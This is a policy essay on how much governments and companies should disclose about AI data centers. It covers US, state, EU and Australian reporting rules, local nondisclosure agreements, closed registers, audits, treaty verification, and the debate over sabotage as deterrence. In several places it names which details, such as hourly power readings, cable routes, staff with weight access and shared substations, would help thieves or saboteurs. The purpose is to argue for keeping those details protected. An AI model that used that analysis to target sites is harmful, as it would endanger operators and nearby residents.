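The *Data Center Transparency Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would have the federal Energy Information Administration (EIA) collect figures on each data center's energy consumption every six months but publish only state totals. The bill was still in committee in June, according to BillTrack50.

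A state total can reveal a single site's electricity use. If New Carlisle's computing equipment ran at full capacity for half a year, it would use about 4.5 million megawatt-hours. In a state with few other data centers, a sudden rise of that size between consecutive reports would reveal the new site's consumption, but in Virginia, which has hundreds, it would be hard to attribute to one site. The residents of New Carlisle would receive only a figure for Indiana, which wouldn't show the effect on their own town.

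Senator Dick Durbin's bill, as Compute Law Blog describes it, would give local officials more information. Operators would report each site's energy and water use to the state, which would share the data with local governments and send anonymized totals to federal agencies for regional reports. A House version, the *Data Center Water and Energy Transparency Act of 2026*, followed in July. Later that month, other House members introduced the *Data Center Resource Disclosure Act* (2026), which would order the Commerce Department to survey the resources that data centers consume.

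In the Senate, Mark Warner's *Data Center Tax Accountability and Disclosure Act of 2026* would require operators to report electricity and water use, and would deny AI data centers a tax break that lets companies deduct the cost of equipment sooner. The reporting duty would cover sites of 25 megawatts or more, whether or not they run AI, according to *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* by the law firm King & Spalding. These sites would also have to report their backup power and how far the building sits from the property line. A saboteur might want both facts, but satellite images and air quality permits often reveal them already.

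#### The bill that would publish locations

Representative LaMonica McIver's bill would go furthest towards publishing addresses. Under the *AI Data Center Site Selection Transparency Act of 2026*, a company would have to issue a press release at least 180 days before taking a "definitive step" towards building an AI data center. The release would give the project's location, resource needs and estimated environmental impact, which an independent party would have to analyse. The company would also have to post signs at the site and send letters to people in the area. The Federal Trade Commission would enforce these requirements. The office of Rep. André Carson, one of the bill's sponsors, says the bill would give communities time to organise and respond.

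The announcement would add almost nothing to what an attacker can learn about a gigawatt site. But the bill has no minimum size. Its definition includes any leased or converted part of a building that a company has designed for AI work, which could mean a few rooms in an office block. Outsiders would probably not find such a site without the announcement. A minimum of 25 megawatts, as in Warner's bill, would remove most of this risk and still cover the projects that strain a town's water and power.

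The bill contains no exception for security. It would also forbid nondisclosure agreements "with respect to a government entity". If courts read those words broadly, a company could no longer ask the fire department to sign such an agreement before handing over a floor plan. Many state records laws exempt security plans, so the floor plan would not automatically become public, but the company might share less with the firefighters who would have to enter the building in an emergency.

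### State laws and official surveys

States have moved faster than Congress. Compute Law Blog counts more than 190 state bills on AI data centers in 2025, of which more than two dozen became law. The blog's examples show how little these laws have to do with AI models:

- Texas requires a company that wants a grid connection to disclose its other connection requests in the state and its backup generation.
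- Iowa requires data centers to report to its revenue department how much electricity and backup fuel they buy each year.
- Minnesota can ask the largest water users to estimate their consumption before they apply for a permit.
- Virginia's legislature passed a measure in 2026 under which water utilities report the volume they supply to data centers each month.

None of these duties would reveal to an attacker which developer uses a site or where it keeps its checkpoints. Some of the information goes only to an agency, so residents may still have to file a public records request to see it.

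Three governors have vetoed broader reporting bills. According to the blog, California's governor objected to rigid reporting requirements for an important industry, Virginia's governor objected to red tape, and New Jersey's governor wanted the data anonymized to protect proprietary information. None is reported to have cited the risk of theft or sabotage, an obvious argument if they thought water and energy figures endangered the sites. Other states are still considering such measures, and Caltech's *Annotated state legislation on data center reporting* includes a California bill from January 2026 that would have the state's energy commission collect data from data center owners.

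Voluntary reporting has worked badly. When the EIA tried a survey in 2021, only one of 20 private data centers responded, and most respondents skipped questions such as how many servers they had. In 2026 the agency began new voluntary surveys of 196 companies with 1,066 facilities in Texas, Washington state and the Washington, D.C., area. It plans a mandatory national survey afterwards.

The law firm Nixon Peabody (2026) advised data center companies to prepare for the mandatory survey by recording hourly energy use and checking whether their nondisclosure agreements conflict with the new duties. Hourly figures need more protection than annual ones because they would show an attacker whether a strike had taken a site offline.

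### Redactions in California and New York

California's main AI safety law, SB 53, signed by Governor Newsom on 29 September 2025 (Office of the Governor of California, 2025), takes a different approach to secrecy. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), it applies to developers who train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks that describes how they protect unreleased weights from theft or tampering by insiders and outsiders.

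A developer may redact what it must to protect its trade secrets, its cybersecurity, public safety or national security. It must describe what kind of information it has removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy allows, and keep the full version for five years. Readers can therefore see that something is missing and may learn whether the company removed it to deter thieves or to keep it from competitors. The weakness is that the developer itself decides what to redact, and no official has to approve the redactions before publication.

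California's SB 53 does not require anyone to report where a model was trained. Large developers do send the state's Office of Emergency Services confidential summaries of the risks from models they use internally. An earlier version of the bill would have made these assessments public, according to an analysis by the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee.

Developers must report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, but the theft of weights counts as one only if it leads to death or injury. According to the committee's analysis, amendments limited some types of incident to those that cause actual harm. A developer might therefore have no duty under this law to report that a spy had copied a frontier model. Incident reports are also exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish an annual summary without names, so Californians may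 learn how many serious incidents occurred but not at which companies.

The final version of New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, largely follows California's law. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework, which they may redact on similar grounds, and to register with a new state office. The register covers companies rather than buildings, so its entries would reveal very little about where developers train their models.

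### European Union rules

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers of general-purpose models to write technical documentation and give it to the EU's AI Office on request. The documentation must cover the compute used in training, the training time, and the model's known or estimated energy consumption, but it need not include the address of the training site. Developers of the most capable models must also adequately protect the model and its physical infrastructure. The European Commission must publish a list of these models.

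Officials who receive the documentation must protect trade secrets and security interests. They may request only information that is strictly necessary for their work, and they must have adequate cybersecurity to protect it. These limits address the risk that a regulator will collect an entire security plan just because it can. The public can see which models the Commission considers most capable, but not the documentation on how or where a company trained them.

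Data centers report separately under energy law. European Commission rules adopted in 2024 cover sites with at least 500 kilowatts of IT power, about one two-thousandth of New Carlisle's capacity. Each year, operators send a European database each site's municipality, floor area, electricity and water consumption, and other data. Data centers used only for defence or civil protection are exempt.

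The public can see totals and averages for each country and for the whole EU. The rules keep figures for individual sites confidential, and the stated reason is the owner's commercial interests rather than security. The underlying directive also requires operators to publish much of the same information about their own sites, except where the law protects trade secrets or confidentiality. A resident's access may therefore depend on how broadly the local operator defines a trade secret.

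### Nondisclosure agreements with local officials

In the United States, private contracts often keep residents from learning facts that no law makes secret. Companies commonly ask local officials to sign nondisclosure agreements (NDAs) before applying for permission to build. *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*, an article in the property publication Bisnow, cites a University of Mary Washington study in which 25 of 31 local officials surveyed in Virginia had signed NDAs about data centers.

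That is about four in five, though the share may be lower outside Virginia, which has an unusually large number of data centers. The figure also doesn't show what each agreement covered or how long it lasted. An NDA that hides a company's name for a month during talks about land harms the public less than one that hides a site's water use for years.

Compute Law Blog reports that nondisclosure agreements prevent utilities in several states from releasing data centers' water consumption. When a television station in Georgia requested such records, it received them with the water figures blacked out. Georgia legislators responded with a bill that would stop local governments from signing agreements that conceal energy and water use. The bill was still pending in May 2026.

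The clearest harm from this secrecy is that residents learn about a project only after officials have discussed it for months. In Boyd County, Kentucky, the cloud company TeraWulf wants to build a 285-acre campus. Bisnow reported that much of the anger at a three-hour public meeting was about officials having known of the plan months earlier. One resident told them, "You’re starting it off shady." By then he had reason to doubt anything they said about noise or water, even if it was true.

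This distrust also hurts companies. Bisnow describes secrecy as a repeated cause of failed projects. It reports that the developer DBT Data wanted to build in a community that had rejected five earlier proposals, whose developers had refused to reveal who would use the site and other important details. DBT promised to share its detailed plans before filing them, and its chief executive said it now has the community's support. He has an interest in telling this story, and one case doesn't show that openness usually wins approval.

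Microsoft announced in March 2026 that it would stop signing nondisclosure agreements with local governments, saying it wanted to strengthen public trust. It was the first major technology company to do so. At a later hearing in Ohio, Google, Amazon and Meta declined to make the same promise. Microsoft owns some of the world's largest training sites, including Fairwater, so its decision suggests that it doesn't consider these agreements essential to the sites' security. It can still withhold floor plans and guard schedules, since it promised only to stop binding local officials to secrecy.

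### Commercial secrets defended as security

Companies give several reasons for wanting NDAs, and most are commercial. Neila Wilson, who works on data centers at Visa, said that the price of land rises as soon as the seller learns who is buying it. A developer saves money by staying anonymous, and the landowner receives less. Keeping the buyer's name secret until the sale would be enough to avoid the higher price, so this reason doesn't explain why the water figures should stay secret after the building opens.

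McIver's bill would conflict with this motive because signing an option to buy land designated for an AI data center counts as a definitive step, so a company would have to announce the location six months before securing the price. It might avoid this by buying farmland before anyone designated it for AI, so the bill could push companies to make more anonymous purchases.

Google and other large cloud companies argue that NDAs protect proprietary information about building designs, new technology and their plans for future sites. The commercial and security reasons for secrecy overlap here, since a floor plan is useful to both a competitor and a thief. But officials can keep the plan secret and still disclose how much water the building will need.

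Bisnow reports that the data center industry has long valued "security through obscurity" as a competitive and operational advantage. TJ Ciccone, a vice president at Oracle, disputed the charge that the industry hides information, saying that almost every project goes through a public process that exposes everything about it, whether or not officials signed an NDA. If he is right, an NDA only delays disclosure, while the site still holds nothing worth stealing or destroying.

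Arguments for keeping water use secret also tend to be commercial. Compute Law Blog reports that technology companies say competitors could use water data to infer a facility's design. This is plausible, because dividing a site's water use by its electricity use gives a good idea of how it cools its chips. Yet Google reports that one facility in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about a billion gallons of drinking water in 2024. Microsoft publishes a company total but no site figures, and Amazon publishes an efficiency measure but no total. If site figures were dangerous, the companies would probably agree more closely about publishing them.

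#### AI Now's case against trade secret exemptions

The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, wants states to stop companies from using trade secret claims to hide the effects of their data centers. *Amend State Transparency Laws to Ensure Public Disclosure* lists information that governments should always release, including noise studies, energy and water use, emissions, jobs, tax relief, and the names of every company involved. AI Now would also forbid developers from using shell companies to hide their identities.

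One of AI Now's examples is a dispute in Oregon between officials and a newspaper over records of Google's water use. The city of The Dalles sued the newspaper with Google's support, though AI Now says that Google itself sued. The city released the records in 2022, and they showed that Google's data centers had used more than a quarter of the city's water in the previous year. Residents could hardly judge plans for more data centers without that figure, and no attack on the site is publicly known to have followed the release.

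AI Now also wants developers to submit digital copies, because some developers let people view documents only in person or on a video call. The reading rooms for chemical accident scenarios support this demand, since few people visit them.

### Do residents want the dangerous details?

Most of residents' questions can be answered without the extra detail that could help an attacker. The table is a judgement based on the evidence about theft and sabotage, and is not taken from any law.

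| Subject | What residents need | What could help an attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Peak demand and annual consumption | Hourly readings and cable routes |
| Water | Annual volume and source | Plans of pumps and pipes |
| Noise | Loudness at nearby homes | An exact plan of the cooling machinery |
| Pollution | Number of generators and annual emissions | How long the fuel reserve would last |
| Tax relief | Its value and conditions | Detailed equipment lists behind the claim |
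| Companies | The owner and the builder | An AI tenant nobody has announced |

A data center's annual electricity use reveals how fully its owner uses it. For example, a site that can draw 1,000 megawatts and uses 7 million megawatt-hours in a year averages about 799 megawatts over the year's 8,760 hours, or about 80% of its capacity. A competitor or an investor would like to know that because the building is very expensive, but a saboteur would gain almost nothing from it.

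Tax relief is similar. If an exemption from a 7% sales tax saves a company $700 million, the company has bought about $10 billion of equipment. Competitors would learn more from that figure than from Epoch AI's cost estimates, but it would not help a thief enter the building. Residents have a particularly strong claim to know the amount of tax relief because the money would otherwise have paid for public services, and a company that asks for public money can reasonably expect to lose some commercial privacy.

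The documents behind such figures need more care. A tax claim might include invoices listing the exact servers and network equipment, which an attacker could match against known flaws. A noise study may include a map of every chiller and pump, but residents worried about sleep need the noise level at their homes more than details of the equipment.

The tenant's name is the hardest detail to decide whether to disclose. AI Now wants developers to disclose end users, and DBT's experience suggests that residents care who the tenant is. Many builders can't tell them because they have signed NDAs with the technology companies that will use the site. A community might reasonably want to know whether the future tenant has broken promises in another town, but a thief can also learn from the name that the site is worth targeting.

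Residents can enforce limits on noise, water and emissions against the owner or operator without knowing whose model is running inside, so they need the tenant's name less than AI Now's list implies. This argument fails where the tenant itself receives tax relief or negotiates with the town, because the public then needs to know who is getting its money.

AI Now's proposal would be safer if legislators adopted its list but not its broadest wording, which describes information collected during an application as neither sensitive nor secret. An application may include a floor plan for the fire inspector or a description of the alarms, and a court could read a law with that wording as requiring their release. If the law instead listed the figures that companies must always publish, a town could release the annual water total without arguing about the rest of the file.

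## Registers open to authorities but closed to the public

Residents can learn how much water and electricity a data center uses without learning who rents its chips. A regulator who supervises AI developers also needs to know who the tenants are, and a register that only officials can read is one way to provide that information. Australia has had such a register since 2018. It covers power stations, ports, hospitals and other important assets, including some data centers.

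### Australia's closed register

Under Australia's *Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018*, the head of the Department of Home Affairs keeps a Register of Critical Infrastructure Assets and must ensure it does not become public. The company responsible for an asset reports its location, the area it serves, who operates it and under what arrangements, and the name and citizenship of the company's chief executive.

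Investors also have to report if they and their associates hold at least 10% of the asset or can influence how it is run. They give the size of their stake and name the owners above them. They also disclose whether anyone they appointed to the governing board can directly access the systems that control the asset. Companies and investors have 30 days to report a change.

According to the Critical Infrastructure Security Centre's *Direct Interest Holder* page, the register lets the government identify who owns and controls each asset and which work is outsourced or sent abroad. This could help protect a training site, because a foreign state may find it easier to buy influence over a site's owner than to break in.

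Companies enter an asset's exact location on the registration form. According to the Department of Home Affairs' *Critical Infrastructure Asset Registration Form Guidance* (2025), the government uses the location in a model that tracks how natural disasters and other hazards might affect the country's infrastructure. Companies don't have to describe the asset's capacity, name its main customers or give most details of its suppliers.

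These choices make sense for a government that wants to know which services a storm might interrupt. They would serve an AI regulator poorly, because a regulator can often find a large site's address in a permit but may have no other way to learn who its tenants are. However, leaving out the tenants does make the register less useful to a thief.

However, one compulsory question could help a thief. If another company holds data about an asset's operating systems, research or risk management, the form requires the names of that company and any cloud service involved. Anyone who obtained the answer would know where to look for the security plan.

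#### Who may read it

Home Affairs officials need written authorisation to share protected information with other parts of government, and it must specify which kinds of information they may share. They can share the information with federal ministers responsible for any of nine subjects, including defence, taxation and investment promotion. They can also share it with ministers for law enforcement, emergency management and the relevant industry in eight states and territories. The police can also receive it, as can the ministers' staff and agencies.

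Recipients may use the information only for the purpose the department shared it for. Anyone who discloses it without authorization can face two years in prison, and courts generally can't order anyone to hand it over.

That is still a large number of readers. A minister who promotes investment may have a good reason to know who owns a gas network, but he hardly needs the coordinates of its main junctions. The information could leak from any office that keeps a copy, and the Act does more to restrict how people use copies than to limit how many there are.

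Some assets get stronger secrecy. The minister can privately declare an asset critical if public knowledge of its importance would endanger national security, and revealing that the declaration exists may be a crime.

#### Frontier sites may fall outside it

The Act treats a data center as critical only if it mainly handles important data for governments or for the operators of other critical assets. The advocacy group Global Shield Australia argues in its *Submission to the Consultation on the Independent Review* (2025) that this test may miss the sites where developers train frontier models. It gives the example of a data center in Sydney used to train a model that hospitals and electricity grids later rely on. During training, the main customer is the AI developer, so the site may not qualify as critical.

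Global Shield proposes covering every data center that trains or serves frontier models, perhaps only above a compute threshold. In *Submission on the Security of Critical Infrastructure Act 2018 review*, Nicholls also lists AI services among the gaps in the Act's coverage.

The government may close this gap. *SoCI Act 2.0* (Bloch, Rountree and colleagues, 2026) reports that the government accepted in principle all six recommendations of an independent review and proposed 21 measures. *Will you be caught by an expanded SOCI for a new era?* (Maddocks, 2026) explains that one of these measures would cover data centers of one megawatt or more, a threshold the government called "low relative to industry norms". The measures were still proposals when the consultation closed on 31 July 2026.

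Small sites are hard to recognise from outside, so a leaked Australian register would reveal many addresses that attackers couldn't easily find themselves. Registering only sites of at least 10 megawatts would avoid most of this problem, but it would miss small sites that hold a copy of a finished model.

Gilbert + Tobin's *Independent review of the SOCI Act* notes that the reviewer found better awareness among company boards and better information about incidents, but also too much complexity and duplication. These findings concern the whole Act, so they don't show how useful or secure the register is.

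The UK government's *Data centres* policy paper, updated in March 2026, says that larger data centers will have to manage their security risks under the supervision of Ofcom, the communications regulator.

### Limiting what a reader can learn

A government can publish regional totals instead of figures for each site, as with the state electricity totals proposed in Congress. Such totals protect a site only if the region has others of similar size. If a region has one site of 1,000 megawatts and two of 40 and 30, the total of 1,070 reveals the largest site's capacity to within 7%. The owner of the 40-megawatt site can subtract its own capacity and get within 3%. Statistical agencies commonly withhold a total when one contributor dominates it, or merge the region with its neighbours. Frontier sites dominate most regions, so totals would protect them poorly.

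Delaying publication protects only information that loses its value to attackers over time. An address remains useful to a saboteur as long as the building stands, and residents need to know about a project before construction begins. Delay works better for figures on how much of a site is running, which are most useful to an attacker just after a strike. Researchers could still use those figures a year later to study the industry's growth.

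#### Separate storage

The government can keep addresses in one database and descriptions of security in another, with different administrators and encryption keys. If each database has a 10% chance of leaking and the leaks are independent, the chance that both leak is 1%, but it is close to 10% if one administrator's password opens both. The intruder who reached the American chemical security system in 2024 might have obtained addresses, weaknesses and security plans together because one system held them all.

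Separation also fails if the description alone is enough to identify the site. Replacing a site's name with a code number achieves little when the text mentions 18 buildings and Amazon's chips.

Australia partly avoids the problem by leaving the main security document with the company. Operators of many critical assets must write and follow a risk management program, but they normally send the government only an annual report. The government can demand much more from operators of the assets it considers most important, including vulnerability assessments and plans for responding to cyberattacks. Its files may then describe the weaknesses of the sites an attacker would most like to reach.

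#### Access logs

A log of who opened which entry, and when, can expose an official who reads hundreds of files unrelated to his work. The log is most useful if software checks it continuously. Linwei Ding uploaded Google's files for about a year before the company noticed, and an unread log would not have helped it catch him sooner.

An intruder with control of the whole system could erase the log, so a separate agency should hold a copy. The log itself needs protection, because it shows which sites the security services are investigating.

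Officials could also add a few fictitious sites, a common trick for detecting stolen data. If someone tries to hack or visit a site that exists only in the register, the register has probably leaked. Regulators would have to know which entries are false, and a government could not use this trick in a declaration to a treaty partner.

### A public verdict without the findings

An outside auditor can inspect a site, give the detailed findings to the operator and the regulator, and tell the public only whether the site met the required standard. Cloud companies' auditors already do something similar. They write a detailed report (SOC 2), which customers usually read under a confidentiality agreement, and a short public version (SOC 3). These audits don't test whether a site could protect model weights from a foreign state.

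A verdict needs a date, the name of the standard and a description of what the auditor examined. A site that passed in January may have added several buildings by December. If the auditor examined only the chip owner's systems, the verdict doesn't show how well a tenant protects its own accounts.

Publishing a failed audit would warn the site's customers, but thieves would also learn which site is weak. The auditor could give the operator 90 days to repair the weakness before publishing anything, as security researchers often do when they find software flaws. But if nine of ten sites had a verdict, attackers would suspect the tenth. Publishing one verdict for each company rather than each site, on the same day every year, would make the weak site harder to identify.

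The auditor's independence matters too, because the public can't check the findings. An operator that chooses and pays its own auditor can look for a lenient one. The regulator could assign the auditor and charge the operator, or do the inspection itself. McKernon and colleagues want governments to run their proposed model registry directly, with little outsourcing, which would limit how many people see the files. But if the same officials collected the secrets and judged the security, nobody would check their work. Australia's proposed reforms include periodic independent assurance of companies' risk management programs, although Maddocks does not mention a public verdict.

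### Who should see each detail

The table shows one way to divide the details of a frontier training site among audiences. This division is a judgement based on the evidence about theft, sabotage and public needs. No country is known to have a register of training sites that works this way. The table lists each detail beside the widest audience that should see it, so a regulator would also see everything the public sees.

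| Detail | Widest audience | Reason | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Town and owner of a large site | Public | Permits and satellite images already reveal them | An official list could inspire new attackers |
| Annual power, water and emissions | Public | Residents live with the effects | Competitors learn how fully the owner uses the site |
| Audit verdict | Public | Customers and voters can see whether anyone checked | A missing verdict suggests a weak site |
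| Address of a small, unmarked site | Regulator | Outsiders can't easily find it | Its neighbours have the same interests as those of a large site |
| Exact number and type of chips | Regulator | Officials need it to enforce compute limits | Researchers can't check the government's figures |
| Unannounced tenants | Regulator | Officials must know whose models run there | Residents can't judge the tenant's record |
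| Substations or cables that several sites share | Security agency | One attack could stop several sites | Utilities and emergency planners may need it urgently |
| Unrepaired weaknesses that a state could exploit | Security agency | The agency may know who is exploiting them | Its hackers may want to use the same flaws elsewhere |
| Floor plans, alarms and guard rotas | No register | Inspectors can read them on site | The operator could alter them before a visit |
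| Staff with access to the weights | No register | A leak would show spies whom to bribe | Nobody could spot a suspect who moves between companies |
| Checkpoints and weights | No register | A copy would be the model itself | Inspectors can't repeat the training to verify it |

Where floor plans are kept depends on whether inspectors can trust what the operator shows them. An operator could give the regulator a cryptographic hash of each document, a short string of characters that changes if anyone alters the file. An inspector could later recompute the hash to confirm that the plan hadn't changed, and a thief could not reconstruct the plan from the hash. A matching hash wouldn't prove that the original plan was accurate, so the inspector would still have to walk through the building.

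The fire service also needs a site plan before an emergency. A locked box at the gate could hold a copy that shows exits, batteries and fuel tanks but not where the model weights are stored.

### Power and permits in exchange for security

Companies have reasons to avoid expensive security even if a regulator can see their weaknesses. The Institute for Progress, an American think tank, argued in 2025 that an AI developer spending enough to keep out China's best hackers may fall behind its competitors. A theft would also harm the public, who have no say in how much the developer spends to prevent it.

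The institute proposed that the US government help developers get power faster if they commit to stronger security. The government would create "Special Compute Zones" for clusters of at least five gigawatts, help finance power plants and speed up permits. Intelligence agencies would help with defences that private companies lack the expertise to build.

The institute's cost figures suggest that the government has considerable bargaining power. It put the capital cost of a data center at about $45,000 per H100, or $11,250 a year over four years, and electricity at about 5% of that yearly amount. For a site with 100,000 chips, the equipment and building would cost about $1.1 billion a year and the electricity about $56 million. If the finished site stood idle for six months waiting for a grid connection, the delay would cost as much as ten years of electricity. A developer might therefore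 accept demanding conditions for an earlier connection, even without a discount on power.

The government would lose much of this influence once it had granted everything the developer wanted. It could keep some by approving the site in stages and connecting the second half to the grid only after the first passed an audit. The permit office would need only the auditor's verdict, so it would not have to store the security plan. This approach would have less effect on developers that generate their own power or already have their permits.

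President Biden ordered a limited version of the institute's bargain in January 2025, with security requirements for companies that built AI data centers on federal land. The institute considered these requirements too weak. President Trump revoked the order that July and issued another that speeds up permits for large data centers but sets no comparable conditions on protecting weights. The full bargain has not been put into effect.

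### Declaring sites to other governments

A government may also want to tell a rival state something that it keeps from its own public. Under the New START treaty, which expired in February 2026, the United States and Russia exchanged data about their nuclear missiles and bases and inspected each other's sites. The treaty barred them from publishing coordinates or site diagrams unless both agreed, but national totals were public. Inspections stopped during the pandemic in 2020, and Russia suspended its participation in 2023, so even an established exchange depends on political relations.

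An AI agreement would need similar declarations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* proposes that states declare their chips and that inspectors count them and install cameras to make sure none leave. Inspectors would also track chips from the factory, because hidden data centers may be hard to find and few companies make the chips. They could then compare each state's declaration with production records. If a country bought 200,000 chips and declared 150,000, inspectors would know to ask about the other 50,000.

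Inspectors also need the list to be nearly complete. The paper describes "compute accounting", in which a site logs its work and shows that too little chip time remains for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, which provide 7.2 million chip-hours in 30 days, and inspectors can verify how the operator used 6.5 million of them. At 40% of the chips' theoretical speed, the other 700,000 hours would allow:

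700,000 × 3,600 seconds × 0.4 × 10¹⁵ operations a second ≈ 10²⁴ operations

That is about 1% of a 10²⁶-operation training run, so the site could not have completed one alone that month. But 100 such sites could have, if they were able to train a single model together. The paper warns that even sites with about 5,000 chips might combine this way.

#### How inspectors could avoid learning secrets

Inspectors could count warheads without learning how to build one, but an inspector at a training site could copy files stored there. Several methods in the paper would reduce how much the inspector needs to see.

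One proposal would check a chip's approximate location without a visit by timing its replies to messages from servers around the world. The delay limits how far away the chip can be. Light travels about 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so if a server receives a reply within 10 milliseconds of sending a message, the chip can't be more than 1,500 kilometres away. Using several servers can narrow the area further without revealing the building. The method depends on a secret key inside the chip, and researchers have extracted similar keys from servers by physical attack.

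Another method restricts the connections between chips. Inspectors might allow groups of 128 chips to communicate quickly among themselves but only slowly with other groups. The slow links could carry a model's answers to users, but not the constant exchange of data that large training runs need. Inspectors would check the cables without seeing the code, and the slow links would also delay a thief who tried to copy the weights.

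Some checks require more access. Inspectors could repeat a sample of the declared work in a data center that both countries trust not to leak it, but the paper calls this requirement "a tall order". A secure processor attached to each chip could instead check the work and report only whether it followed the rules. The paper estimates that engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

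According to the paper, physical inspections could begin immediately if governments allowed them, and staff interviews and whistleblower protections should also work well. Most of the paper's other methods need years of research. No known treaty in force requires states to declare their training sites.

### Sabotage as a deterrent

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that a state would sabotage a rival's attempt to build AI powerful enough to dominate it. The state would start with spying and covert cyberattacks and, if these failed, might bomb data centers. They call the resulting standoff Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They think the threat of sabotage could make the world safer, because neither side gains much by racing ahead if it expects the other to stop it.

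This argument reverses the usual case for hiding a site, because a state can't credibly threaten a data center it can't find. It also makes some physical defenses look dangerous. If the UAE put its data centers under mountains and surrounded them with missile interceptors, a rival would have less power to stop a reckless project there. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang recommend building large data centers far from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people.

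Critics reply that a building's location does not reveal what its owner is about to achieve. Jason Ross Arnold (2025), in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, points out that foreign intelligence services can watch chips and buildings but may miss a breakthrough in algorithms. David Abecassis (2025), in *Refining MAIM*, argues that the proposal does not set clear enough limits. A state that doesn't know what would provoke an attack can't reliably avoid one, and if a project crosses a limit only at the last moment, the other side has no time to react.

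A calculation with invented numbers shows how serious the first objection is. Suppose 1% of large projects are close to a dangerous breakthrough, and spies raise the alarm for 90% of those and 10% of the rest. Only about 8% of alarms would then be correct, so a state that bombed a data center after every alarm would usually attack a harmless project. If inspections reduced the false alarm rate from 10% to 1%, about 48% of alarms would be correct, which is far better but still poor grounds for starting a war.

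The comparison with nuclear weapons is also imperfect, because nuclear deterrence relies on threatening retaliation after an attack, while this version relies on threatening to strike first. That could turn a dispute about computers into a war. Destroying a training site would also leave any copies of the model elsewhere intact, although the owner would lose the machines needed to train a successor.

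Hendrycks and Adam Khoja defended the idea later in 2025 in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, arguing that deterrence can work without perfect information or exact limits, as it has in other conflicts. The attacks in the Gulf show that a state can disable large data centers for months, and Iran's threat against Stargate UAE shows that a state may threaten them to gain leverage. But Iran wanted to protect its power plants, not to slow AI development, so neither case shows that such threats would restrain an AI race.

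Even if the deterrence theory is right, it gives only rival governments a reason to know the locations, and they can already find most large sites by satellite. Giving the same list to a lone attacker would not strengthen deterrence, and his attack might be mistaken for a foreign state's. A confidential exchange between governments, like the one under New START, would therefore serve deterrence better than a public registry.
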